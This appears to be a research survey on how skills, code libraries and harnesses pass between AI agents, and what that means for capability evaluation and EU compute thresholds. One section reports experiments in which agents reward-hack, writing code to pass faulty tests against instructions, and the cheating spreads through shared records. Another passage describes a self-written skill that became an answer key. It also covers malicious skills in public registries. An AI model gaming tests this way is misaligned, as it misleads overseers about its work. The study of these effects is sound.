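In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the system checked that a function loaded without an error, but not that it gave the correct result. About 83% of the whole-task code skills came from tasks the agent had failed. The harness showed the code to the agent as a reference, with a warning not to call functions blindly and advice to copy whatever was useful. The agent had to read the function, decide whether it was correct and adapt it. This may be easier to do with a written procedure than with code.

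Some agents called the functions anyway. With whole-task code skills, GPT-OSS-120B's score on AppWorld fell from 27.3% to 1.0%. In 69% of tasks, it stopped within two steps because it called a stored whole-task function once and then ended its work. With subtask code skills, it stopped this early in only 0.2% of tasks.

SMITH, by contrast, rewarded tools that worked on hidden, harder questions. The models that used these tools called them through a schema, so they did not have to understand or repair the code.

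Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, separated the effects of testing and format. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet learn skills for websites. To test a new function, their system rewrote an earlier successful attempt so that it called the function, and removed any later steps that might have supplied the answer. It kept the function only if the agent could finish the task from there and the function calls had changed the page. They compared four versions on a shopping site:

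| Skill | How the agent used it | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Read it | 32.6 |
| Tested code | Read it | 36.4 |
| Tested code rewritten as text | Read it | 39.0 |
| Tested code | Called it | 40.1 |

When the agent could only read the skills, text did better than code by 2.6 points, which agrees with Feng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues noticed that agents given code to read often tried to call it and failed. When the agent could call the functions, code did slightly better. The largest difference among the three versions that the agent only read was 6.4 points, between untested text and text based on tested code. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since the shopping site has only some of WebArena's 812 tasks.

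Code may not need a test before its first use if a capable agent keeps repairing it. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SpeedRunner, in which a coding agent reviews records of past attempts after every ten tasks and edits a library of functions. The agent can't replay a task to check its changes, but it can see which functions failed and compare older versions of the library.

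With GPT-5.4-mini in both roles, SpeedRunner raised the success rate on BabyAI, a simulated grid world, from about 67% to nearly 100%. The agent produced about an eighth as much text per task as it did without skills. On ScienceWorld, the functions did about as well as written advice, at lower cost. An earlier method that only added functions and never revised them became more expensive as its library grew, at least when Huang and colleagues ran it without its usual replay tests.

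The choice between code and text therefore depends on whether the code works, the consumer can call it, and someone maintains it. In the experiments by Feng, Wang and Huang and their colleagues, the same model wrote and used the code, so it may have understood its own functions especially well. A consumer that borrows code lacks that advantage, so developers have more reason to test the code in advance and provide a clear schema.

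## How shared libraries carry artifacts between models

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose an artifact and gave it to the consumer model. In practice, a developer or an agent first has to find one, often in a public library and without knowing how it will affect that model. Skills are the best-documented case because they have a common file format and large public registries.

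### How a skill reaches another model

Anthropic developed the skill format while working on its coding agent, Claude Code, and launched it in October 2025. Within weeks, developers published thousands of skills on GitHub and wrote software to load them into other agents, including OpenAI's Codex. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the company published the format as an open standard in December 2025 and gave it to the foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in October 2026. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the format. More than 70 agent platforms support it, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

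A skill typically travels in four steps:

1. The writer puts the skill's folder in a code repository, usually on GitHub.
2. A registry lists its name and description. A popular one is skills.sh, which, as an interview by Anthropic explains, Andrew Qu of the hosting company Vercel built.
3. A user finds the skill and runs a command that copies the folder to a place where the harness looks for skills.
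4. The harness lists the skill for the model, which opens it if it seems relevant.

*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's skill for building web pages. Its description limits it to complex pages. The instructions are to run a script that sets up the project, edit the code, and run a second script that bundles everything into a single file. The skill doesn't depend on which company made the model, but the agent must be able to run scripts.

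Many developers skip the registry and copy folders from other projects. In July 2026, Destefanis and colleagues found 3.8 million skill files in public GitHub repositories, and half were exact copies of another file. Some developers also adapt what they copy. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) compares 18,463 skills from skills.sh with 23,199 from individual projects and identifies 3,709 links between a published skill and a local version. Corrections to the original skill don't automatically reach these copies.

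The standard still has no version number, as the German news site KIberblick reports in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026). Anthropic has proposed numbered releases so that developers can state which version their software supports.

### What the adoption figures count

The Agentic AI Foundation reports over 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. *Agent Skills*, a post by Jones on the foundation's website, attributes both figures to the skills.sh registry alone. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 1.55 million skills on the same registry in September 2026. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 million across several sources, but removed duplicates only within each source.

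The figures imply an average of about 280 installations per skill. An installation shows that someone copied the files, but not that an agent ever opened them or that they improved its work.

The counts also leave out who wrote the skills, so they can't show how often one model uses instructions that another model wrote. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring this in *Agent Skill Evolution*, where they reconstructed the histories of 3,159 public skills. Over a third of the 6,957 saved revisions carried the signature of an AI agent or bot, about the same share as for other changes to code. But a signature doesn't show who wrote the first version or how much of the text came from a model. The method also misses text that a person pasted in from a chatbot. Destefanis and colleagues list how many skills agents create as an open research question.

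Authorship can be hard to define even when an artifact's history is known. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from George Washington University's OSPO, describes a skill for reviewing scientific writing. The skill's maker used several AI tools in sequence to condense thirty video lectures by a human expert. The expert supplied the knowledge, but models probably wrote much of the text.

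### What stays behind

A skill can tell an agent to query a company's database, but the agent needs its own connection and permission to do so. Griffiths (2026) notes in *Build once, run on any agent* that tools and permissions remain specific to the host (the software and computer where the agent runs).

Someone who copies only a skill's folder also misses any matching changes to the harness's configuration files, which contain general instructions, settings and connections to tools. Wang and colleagues found that developers changed these files more often in saves that revised a skill than in other saves of similar size.

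Sharing within one company should be easier because colleagues probably have similar tools and access. For example, Jones reports that engineers at the payments company Block use a library of hundreds of skills with four agents: Goose, Codex, Claude and Amp.

### Curated skills and self-written ones

SkillsBench tests how much good skills help with specialist work. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, and nearly all would take a human specialist more than an hour. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on each task, with and without curated skills. The curated skills came from public repositories or from contributors' own expertise.

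With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4 to 26 points. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. They succeeded 1.9% of the time without skills, when they improvised statistical methods, and 68.5% of the time with a skill that specified the distribution US government hydrologists use.

These gains are larger than a typical public skill would produce. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter on their quality scale. The chosen skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills overall. They also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even after this selection, skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks.

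The harness affected how much a model gained from skills. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% without skills and 61.2% with them. In another harness, OpenHands, the same skills raised its score from 42.1% to 53.1%.

Li and colleagues also had three models write their own skills. In one session, each model examined the task and wrote skills without solving it. In a second session, the same model attempted the task with those skills but no memory of the first session. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

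| Model and harness | No skill | Own skills | Curated skills | Curated: gain over nothing | Curated: gain over its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 18.2 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 | 24.8 | 36.3 |

The table compares skills that people had selected and reviewed with skills that a model wrote without testing them. This is not strictly a comparison between human and model writers, because the curated skills may include text that models wrote. The benchmark screened the task instructions for AI-written text, but not the skills.

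Bad advice alone doesn't explain the low scores with self-written skills. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini trajectories that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never mentioned its skills. Skills that an agent doesn't read can't mislead it, so something else about those runs probably caused much of the 11-point losses. Missing runs, 1% to 3% of the total, could explain only a small part.

Some agents followed a bad skill. One skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, although Li and colleagues later changed the test to also accept answers that assumed millimetres. The clearest success was also misleading. The model that wrote the skill had explored the test environment and recorded exactly which parts of an app needed fixing, so the skill was closer to an answer key than a reusable method.

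*SoK* (2026) reports a much smaller loss from self-written skills, 1.3 points on average, on an earlier version of the benchmark. The CoEvoSkills experiments also used an earlier version, and untested skills made little difference there too. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that the tasks have changed since then, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, all three results suggest that models gain little from skills they write without testing.

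### Public skills for programming

Han and colleagues tested whether each of 98 public software engineering skills helped with the work it was meant for. For each skill, a language model wrote ten programming tasks on a real code project, along with automatic checks. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without it. The harness loaded the skill at the start, so the agent couldn't overlook it.

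Across 3,920 such pairs, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. The result was identical in 69% of pairs. Han and colleagues classified four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect.

Ten tasks per skill are too few to detect a small benefit, so some of the 92 may help a little. But with a 5% error rate, about five of 98 useless skills would appear helpful or harmful by chance, which is close to the six found here. Only two of those six had large effects, and both were consistent across all four combinations. A skill for the Viper configuration library raised scores by 17.7 points, and one for asynchronous Python code lowered them by 17.0.

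With the Viper skill, agents used the library in all 40 attempts. Without it, they used the library in 20 and often wrote their own fragile substitute in the others. But skills can contain too much detail. One had a template for the type of file a task required but put the file in a different folder. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template instead of the task, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5%.

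Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on the model and harness. Of the 98 skills, 40 helped Kimi-K2.6 in one harness and hurt it in another. But most effects were close to zero and each attempt ran only once, so chance would produce many such reversals. A skill for testing JavaScript code is better evidence. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41 points, because without it the model installed the testing software in only four of ten tasks. The other three model-harness combinations already installed the software in at least nine of the ten, and they gained much less or lost points.

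The contrast with SkillsBench probably comes from the choice of skills and tasks. SkillsBench paired good skills with tasks that needed them, often in fields where models know little about the usual procedures. Its gains were 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering.

### When the agent has to find the skill

A user of a large registry doesn't know in advance which skill fits a task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 34,198 public skills and made 84 SkillsBench tasks progressively more realistic. Three models, each in its own harness, attempted every task three times. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

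| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, agent told to load them | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated, agent decides | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches, curated skills included | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Given curated skills, Claude gained 20 points when told to load them and 16 when it could choose. It loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of attempts. Adding irrelevant skills to the list reduced that rate to 31%, and Claude's score fell to 43.5%.

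Agents also had trouble finding the right skills. The best search method let the agent try several queries and compare the results, but its top five suggestions included only 65.5% of the curated skills. A single search using the task's description found 47.0%.

Once the curated skills were removed, agents had only the public collection's general skills, and almost all of the benefit disappeared. Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower than with no skills, though gaps of one or two points could easily be chance with 84 tasks. This condition is closest to ordinary use of a registry, but it may understate the benefit for common tasks, which are more likely to have a suitable public skill. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no curated skills, Claude improved from 57.7% to 61.4% with skills it found on its own.

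Agents can also rewrite the skills they find. Liu and colleagues had each agent try the task, judge which skills were useful and combine them into new ones before starting again. Claude's score rose to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench. On SkillsBench, it rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt. Rewriting didn't help Claude when the collection had no curated skills, so the method seems to need relevant material.

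*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents with the correct skill still failed some tasks because of time limits or missing software, and that a related but different skill sometimes helped.

### Faulty and malicious skills

Because skills can include scripts and instruct an agent to act, installing one from a stranger carries some of the same risks as installing software. Estimates of the danger vary widely because auditors examine different registries and count different things.

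Confirmed malicious skills were rare in the largest of these audits. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes 98,380 skills collected from two registries in January 2026. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that the auditors confirmed 157 of them, about 0.16%, as malicious by observing their behavior.

The share of malicious skills was much higher on ClawHub, a registry with few barriers to publishing. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites an audit of the registry that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, 335 of them from a single campaign.

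Faults that aren't necessarily malicious are more common. *SkillProbe* (2026) examined ClawHub's 2,500 most-downloaded skills. Only 9.9% had no security findings, and 30.4% broke a security rule. More popular skills were not noticeably safer.

However, automatic scanners can overstate the problem. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) summarizes a study that started with 2,887 scanner warnings. After the researchers examined the code repositories around the flagged skills, only 0.52% still looked malicious. The survey also cites a review of 75 medical research skills, 57.3% of which fell below the standard for even a limited release.

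Some registries now show security results to users. Plushcap's *Skills Night*, a summary of a Vercel post, mentions partnerships between skills.sh and the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. Tessl's registry gives each skill a security rating. It also shows whether anyone has measured the skill's effect, which matters because a skill can pass a security scan and still make an agent worse. For at least one of Vercel's skills, nobody had measured it.

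Registries could also remove dangerous skills and sign the rest so that users can detect later changes. It is unclear how many registries do either. Removing a skill from a registry does not delete copies that developers have already added to their projects.

*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) proposes that registries admit a skill only after tests with and without it show a benefit. The proposed rules would require a permanent public record of the tests and prevent people from repeatedly resubmitting a skill until it passes by luck. A certificate would apply only to the type of task tested. It should also name the model used in the tests, because controlled tests found losses when skills moved between models.

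### Habits that spread through visible work

Agents can influence each other without exchanging a tool or skill. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents were given programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or violate its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

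When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one in the record still cheated. Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabeled work from six neighbors. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread.

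Unlike a shared skill, the record was not written as advice. It showed agents both a method that worked and a sign that the system accepted it, and the sign of acceptance alone had a large effect. Among agents working alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

In an experiment closer to passing on a file, one agent worked on a problem and wrote notes, and a fresh agent received only those notes before starting a new problem. Of the fresh agents, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had seen an empty record. When the same agent continued to the new problem in one conversation, the figures were 70% and 32%. Passing on only notes therefore reduced the effect of seeing the cheat from 38 percentage points to 7.

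Those notes had not been selected by a system for high scores, and Vaid didn't test skills that had. Several methods described earlier write artifacts from successful attempts or keep artifacts that raise a test score. If a faulty test accepts a cheat, these methods could record the cheat as a useful procedure. Unlike a team's record, the resulting file could then reach agents that had never seen the original work.

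## What borrowed tools mean for judging what a model can do

Developers and regulators often judge a model by tests run around the time of its release. If other people's tools and skills can later improve the model's performance without changing its weights, those tests may understate what it will eventually be able to do.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, described this problem about two years before the skill format existed. They reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it a search engine, showing it solved examples or running several copies of it in a harness. To compare improvements on different tests, they converted each one into a *compute-equivalent gain*:

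1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate the amount of computation, C′, that would produce the higher score through training alone.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much computation. Using tools therefore gave it a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20 on those questions.

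Most of the improvements had gains above 5, meaning they helped as much as more than five times the training would have. Some required fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, while others only changed the prompt. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other researchers' papers, so many of their figures for the gains are rough lower limits. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't mean the model matches one with 20 times the training on other tasks.

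They concluded that far more people can improve a leading model than can train one. They suggested a *safety buffer*, which means applying protective measures before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level.

### Why one score doesn't set a limit

The argument extends to borrowed artifacts as follows:

1. A score belongs to a combination of weights, artifacts and harness.
2. People can copy artifacts and harnesses at almost no cost and use them with models from other makers.
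3. New artifacts keep appearing and copies of old ones persist, so the number of available combinations grows. The best score that the weights can reach may rise, but it won't fall.
4. A test at release covers one or a few combinations. Apart from chance, its result is a lower limit on the best score, not an upper one.

The argument doesn't show how far the best score will rise, or whether users will find the right artifact. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on the size of the effect. Its method tests each change to a skill much as WikiSkill does, but a second, often stronger, model proposes the edits. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores on SpreadsheetBench, with its weights unchanged throughout.

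| Harness | No skill | Skill developed in this harness | Skill developed in the other agent harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct chat | 41.8 | 80.7 | – |
| Codex | 27.5 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| Claude Code | 22.1 | 80.4 | 81.8 |

An evaluator who tested GPT-5.5 in Claude Code without a skill would have concluded that it fails nearly four out of five spreadsheet tasks. Adding a skill, a text file of about 2,000 tokens, reverses that conclusion. The skill includes an instruction to write calculated values instead of formulas, as does Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's spreadsheet skill, so some of the low scores may come from correct formulas that the grader couldn't read. GPT-5.5 may already have been able to do the tasks and lacked only that instruction.

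### Small models with skills and large models without

A small model with skills can score higher than a larger one without them. Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 47.4% with the skills it developed through WikiSkill, while Qwen-3.6-27B averaged 39.4% with none. Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, a summary of the research, reports a similar result, with GPT-5.4-mini averaging 64.3% with skills and GPT-5.4 averaging 59.7% without.

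The 9B model wrote its own skills, so the first comparison doesn't involve borrowing. But the scores Tang and colleagues report for borrowed skills lead to the same result. With the 4B model's skills, the 9B model averaged 47.2%. Even the 4B model averaged 42.8% with skills from the 27B model, more than the 27B model scored without them.

In the second comparison, GPT-5.5 wrote the skills for GPT-5.4-mini. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini write its own skills for two of the benchmarks, and these raised its scores by only about 60% as much. If that share held on all six benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini would score about 58% on average with its own skills, slightly less than GPT-5.4 without skills. With GPT-5.5's skills, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks and lower on two, and nearly half of its total advantage came from DocVQA, a test of reading scanned documents.

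The main objection is that both comparisons withhold skills from the larger model. The following table gives the averages with skills for both.

| Study | Model | No skills | With skills | Gain over nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen-3.5-9B | 29.9 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| | Qwen-3.6-27B | 39.4 | 63.3 | 23.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-nano | 30.7 | 57.4 | 26.7 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.9 | 64.3 | 15.4 |
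| | GPT-5.4 | 59.7 | 72.4 | 12.7 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 82.3 | 23.5 |

When both models have skills, the larger one scores higher in each of the original comparisons. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, since the 4B Qwen model gained only 12.3 points. However, the difference in gains between the 9B and 27B models comes entirely from the spreadsheet benchmark. On the other four benchmarks, both gained an average of 19.6 points. In SkillOpt, the smaller GPT-5.4-nano gained more than twice as much as GPT-5.4.

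Whether the objection matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone choosing between two models should give both skills. To judge whether a small model can perform a particular dangerous task, an evaluator needs to know what it can do with the best available skills, and a larger model's score is only a reference point. The compute-equivalent gain uses the same uneven comparison by design, because it measures how much training an improvement can replace.

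Tests without skills can also give a misleading measure of the difference between models. GPT-5.5 averaged slightly less than GPT-5.4 without skills but 10 points more with them. It was behind without skills because of its low score on OfficeQA, but even excluding that benchmark, its lead grew from 2 points without skills to 10 with them.

### Agent programs that work with other models

A harness can also be borrowed. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) describes an early method in which GPT-4 wrote agent programs and the system tested them with GPT-3.5. One program generated several answers, criticized them and combined the best. The researchers then ran the three best programs for ARC, a set of visual puzzles, with other models.

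*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the changes over 80 rounds, and the system archived working versions so that later rounds could build on any of them. The agent gained finer tools for editing files and began choosing between several attempts. Its score on software repair rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers then replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with other models.

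In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 reads the code, scores and full trajectories of all earlier harnesses before writing the next one. For olympiad mathematics, it wrote 109 programs that search more than 500,000 solved problems for useful examples. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B to choose one of these programs, then tried it with four other models.

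The table compares each borrowed program with a simple baseline. For ARC, the baseline is asking the model to reason step by step, and the borrowed program is the one that did best across the new models.

| Study | Consumer | Simple baseline | Borrowed program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* | Claude Haiku | 4.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 17.7 | 37.0 | 19.3 |
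| | Claude Sonnet | 25.3 | 48.3 | 23.0 |
| *Darwin Godel Machine* | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.0 | 31.7 | 8.7 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 28.8 | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.6 | 34.9 | 6.3 |

The fourth new model in the Meta-Harness test, Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 4 points. The paper reports an average gain of 4.7 points for "five held-out models", but the researchers had used one of the five, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the program. Ordinary keyword search alone provided 3.4 of the 4.7 points.

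The ARC results also look weaker against a better baseline. On Claude Sonnet, the best human-designed program scored 39.3%, about the same as two of the three borrowed programs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result is the most relevant to evaluation. In the simple harness, it solved 19% of software tasks, about the same as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20%. In the improved harness, it solved 59.5%, compared with 50% for the older model. Results from the simple harness understated the newer model's ability and didn't show its advantage over the older one. Its developers could have missed both in their own tests, since the improved harness came from work with a different model.

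None of these three studies built a separate harness for each consumer, so they can't compare a borrowed harness with one built for the model using it. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) makes that comparison for software security agents. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, while one built for Gemma-4-31B raised it by 32.2. The Muse-Glimmer harness also lowered GPT-OSS-120B's rate by 12.2 points. A model's poor result with a borrowed harness is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

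### How much of the ability is in the files

In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (October 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues had six models control a two-armed robot on 18 tasks, such as inserting a key and pouring liquid. After each failed attempt, a model received its score and the reason for the failure, then revised its stored code and notes. These artifacts could change over up to 17 attempts, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

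In later rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 produced over 96% of their actions with tools they had written for themselves. GPT-6 Sol produced 67% of its actions this way, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generated about 99% of theirs directly.

These shares show where the commands came from, but not how much the tools helped the models solve tasks. GPT-6 Astra made only seven tool calls and solved 15 tasks, the most of any model. Opus 5.5 solved 13 and Sonnet 5.5 solved 11. Li and colleagues suggest that the Claude models used tools partly to compensate for weaker perception and spatial reasoning.

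Astra also depended on stored information, mostly notes. In a separate test on six tasks, it succeeded in 15 of 36 later attempts when it kept its files and other records, and in 3 of 36 when it kept nothing. The stored files remained useful when the objects were arranged differently. Without revising the files, Astra succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts on the new arrangements. A low share of tool calls therefore doesn't mean all of the ability is in the weights.

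Files from other tasks sometimes helped too. Sonnet 5.5 needed nine rounds to learn to cover blocks with cups, but succeeded in the first round when it started with files from the other tasks. Li and colleagues report only three such cases. They didn't give one model's files to another, so it is unknown whether Opus 5.5's control code would help a model that is worse at writing its own.

### Limits on the gains

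Artifacts help most when tasks share a procedure that a model can write down. SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's scores by 29 to 39 points on spreadsheets, OfficeQA and LiveMath, but only by 10 to 12 on the other three benchmarks. Similarly, the best GPT-3.5 agents in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* beat step-by-step reasoning by 25 points on mathematics but only by 5 on graduate-level science. The researchers suspect that the model lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, which rearranging its calls could not supply.

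A large gain can also reflect better test-taking. LiveMath often asks which of several statements is the strongest one that a theorem supports. The skill that SkillOpt developed includes a rule to rank the options by strength and avoid true but weaker ones. This rule probably raises scores without making the model better at proving theorems. An evaluator should therefore check whether a skill makes the model better at the dangerous or useful activity itself, or only raises its test score.

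A model also has to be able to carry out the procedure it borrows. GPT-5.4's spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 9.4 points, close to the 11.4 it gained from a skill developed for it. GPT-5.4-nano gained only 3.0 points from the same skill, compared with 19.0 from one developed for it. In the robotics study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on public coding tests but solved only one of the 18 tasks. Being able to write tools apparently didn't make up for its other weaknesses.

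Strong models may gain little from borrowing because they can write what they need. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it repairs software. If a test gives a model enough time and feedback to do this, the score already includes some of what artifacts can add. The score still isn't an upper limit, because a model can gain more from a borrowed artifact than from its own, as GPT-5.4 did with Flash-Lite's spreadsheet skill.

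### Testing a model before release

The results suggest that a safety test should report the harness and artifacts along with the score. It should also include skills that the evaluators have developed for that model over several rounds, because skills the model writes once, without testing, often add nothing. In the WikiSkill experiments, skills from stronger writers were on average only slightly better than a model's own tested skills, so a model's performance with its own tested skills gives a reasonable first estimate of what it could achieve with borrowed ones. Evaluators could then add the best public artifacts for related tasks.

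Developing a skill takes more compute than a single test, but much less than training. SkillOpt used 21 million tokens to develop GPT-5.5's spreadsheet skill and 214 million for its web search skill. It accepted only one to four edits for each benchmark, and the whole 39-point gain on OfficeQA came from one edit.

The right size for a safety buffer is harder to decide. In SkillOpt, average gains ranged from 9 to 27 points depending on the model, and GPT-5.5 gained almost 60 points on spreadsheets in Claude Code. A buffer large enough for the spreadsheet result would be far too cautious for most other tasks. Evaluators could set a different buffer for each ability, based on how much skills have improved other models at similar work.

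Evaluators would also need to consider how easily outsiders can tell a good artifact from a bad one. Microsoft recommends its method where a program or another reliable check can grade the results. Someone can test a hacking tool against copies of real software thousands of times, but can't check most instructions for a laboratory procedure without carrying it out. Hacking tools may therefore improve faster than laboratory instructions.

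Even a thorough test becomes outdated when better artifacts appear. It makes sense to repeat the test, particularly after a new harness or skill produces a large gain on a similar model. A model may need retesting even if its developer has changed nothing.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Some rules use the amount of computation in training as a sign of how capable a model is. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

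The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give two methods for estimating a model's total computation, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act covers computation intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. A skill that someone else writes after release therefore doesn't count toward the Act's computation threshold.

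Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than half the threshold. A skill later gives it a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a task. The model now performs that task as well as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold, but its training total is still 4 × 10²⁴.

The guidelines have a separate test for companies that modify an existing model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, that companies making small modifications shouldn't face all the duties of the original provider.

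Writing a skill would fall far below this limit. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active weight for each token. For a model with 100 billion active weights, the 21.4 million tokens in SkillOpt's spreadsheet run would require about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about a millionth of the limit of a third of 10²⁵. Adding a skill also leaves the weights unchanged, so it probably counts as building an AI system instead of modifying a model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that companies building such systems have their own duties, while the original provider remains responsible for the model.

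Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. A borrowed artifact could therefore affect the decision, but only if the Commission examines the model after the artifact becomes available.

The Commission now has more power to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The threshold may also change. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that dozens of models would soon exceed it and that experts and EU governments wanted an update. Raising it would put fewer models under the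 extra duties, but would also leave out more models that good artifacts could improve.

A training-compute threshold is still useful as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before a model exists, and more training usually improves a model on many tasks, while a skill improves it on a few. But the threshold is a poor guide to the best a model below it can do on any one task.

### Limits on distillation and access to weights

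Giving a model a skill doesn't involve training it, so a rule against distillation that mentions only training wouldn't apply, even though Gemini-3.5-Flash's skills more than doubled Qwen-3.5-4B's score on LiveMath. A rule about any use of a model's outputs could cover skills, but it would be hard to enforce because skills are short. The final skills in SkillOpt had a median length of about 920 tokens, while distillation usually requires a large set of a teacher's answers.

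Rules against distillation can still protect much of a strong model's advantage, because distillation can transfer broader abilities than a skill does. With skills from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-nano averaged 57.4% on SkillOpt's benchmarks, 25 points below GPT-5.5 with its own skills.

Outsiders can improve a model with artifacts even if its weights are private. In the SkillOpt experiments, skills raised the average scores of the GPT-5 models by 13 to 27 points, though OpenAI doesn't publish those models' weights. A developer that keeps the weights private can still refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy of public weights can keep combining them with new artifacts, and the developer can't stop them.

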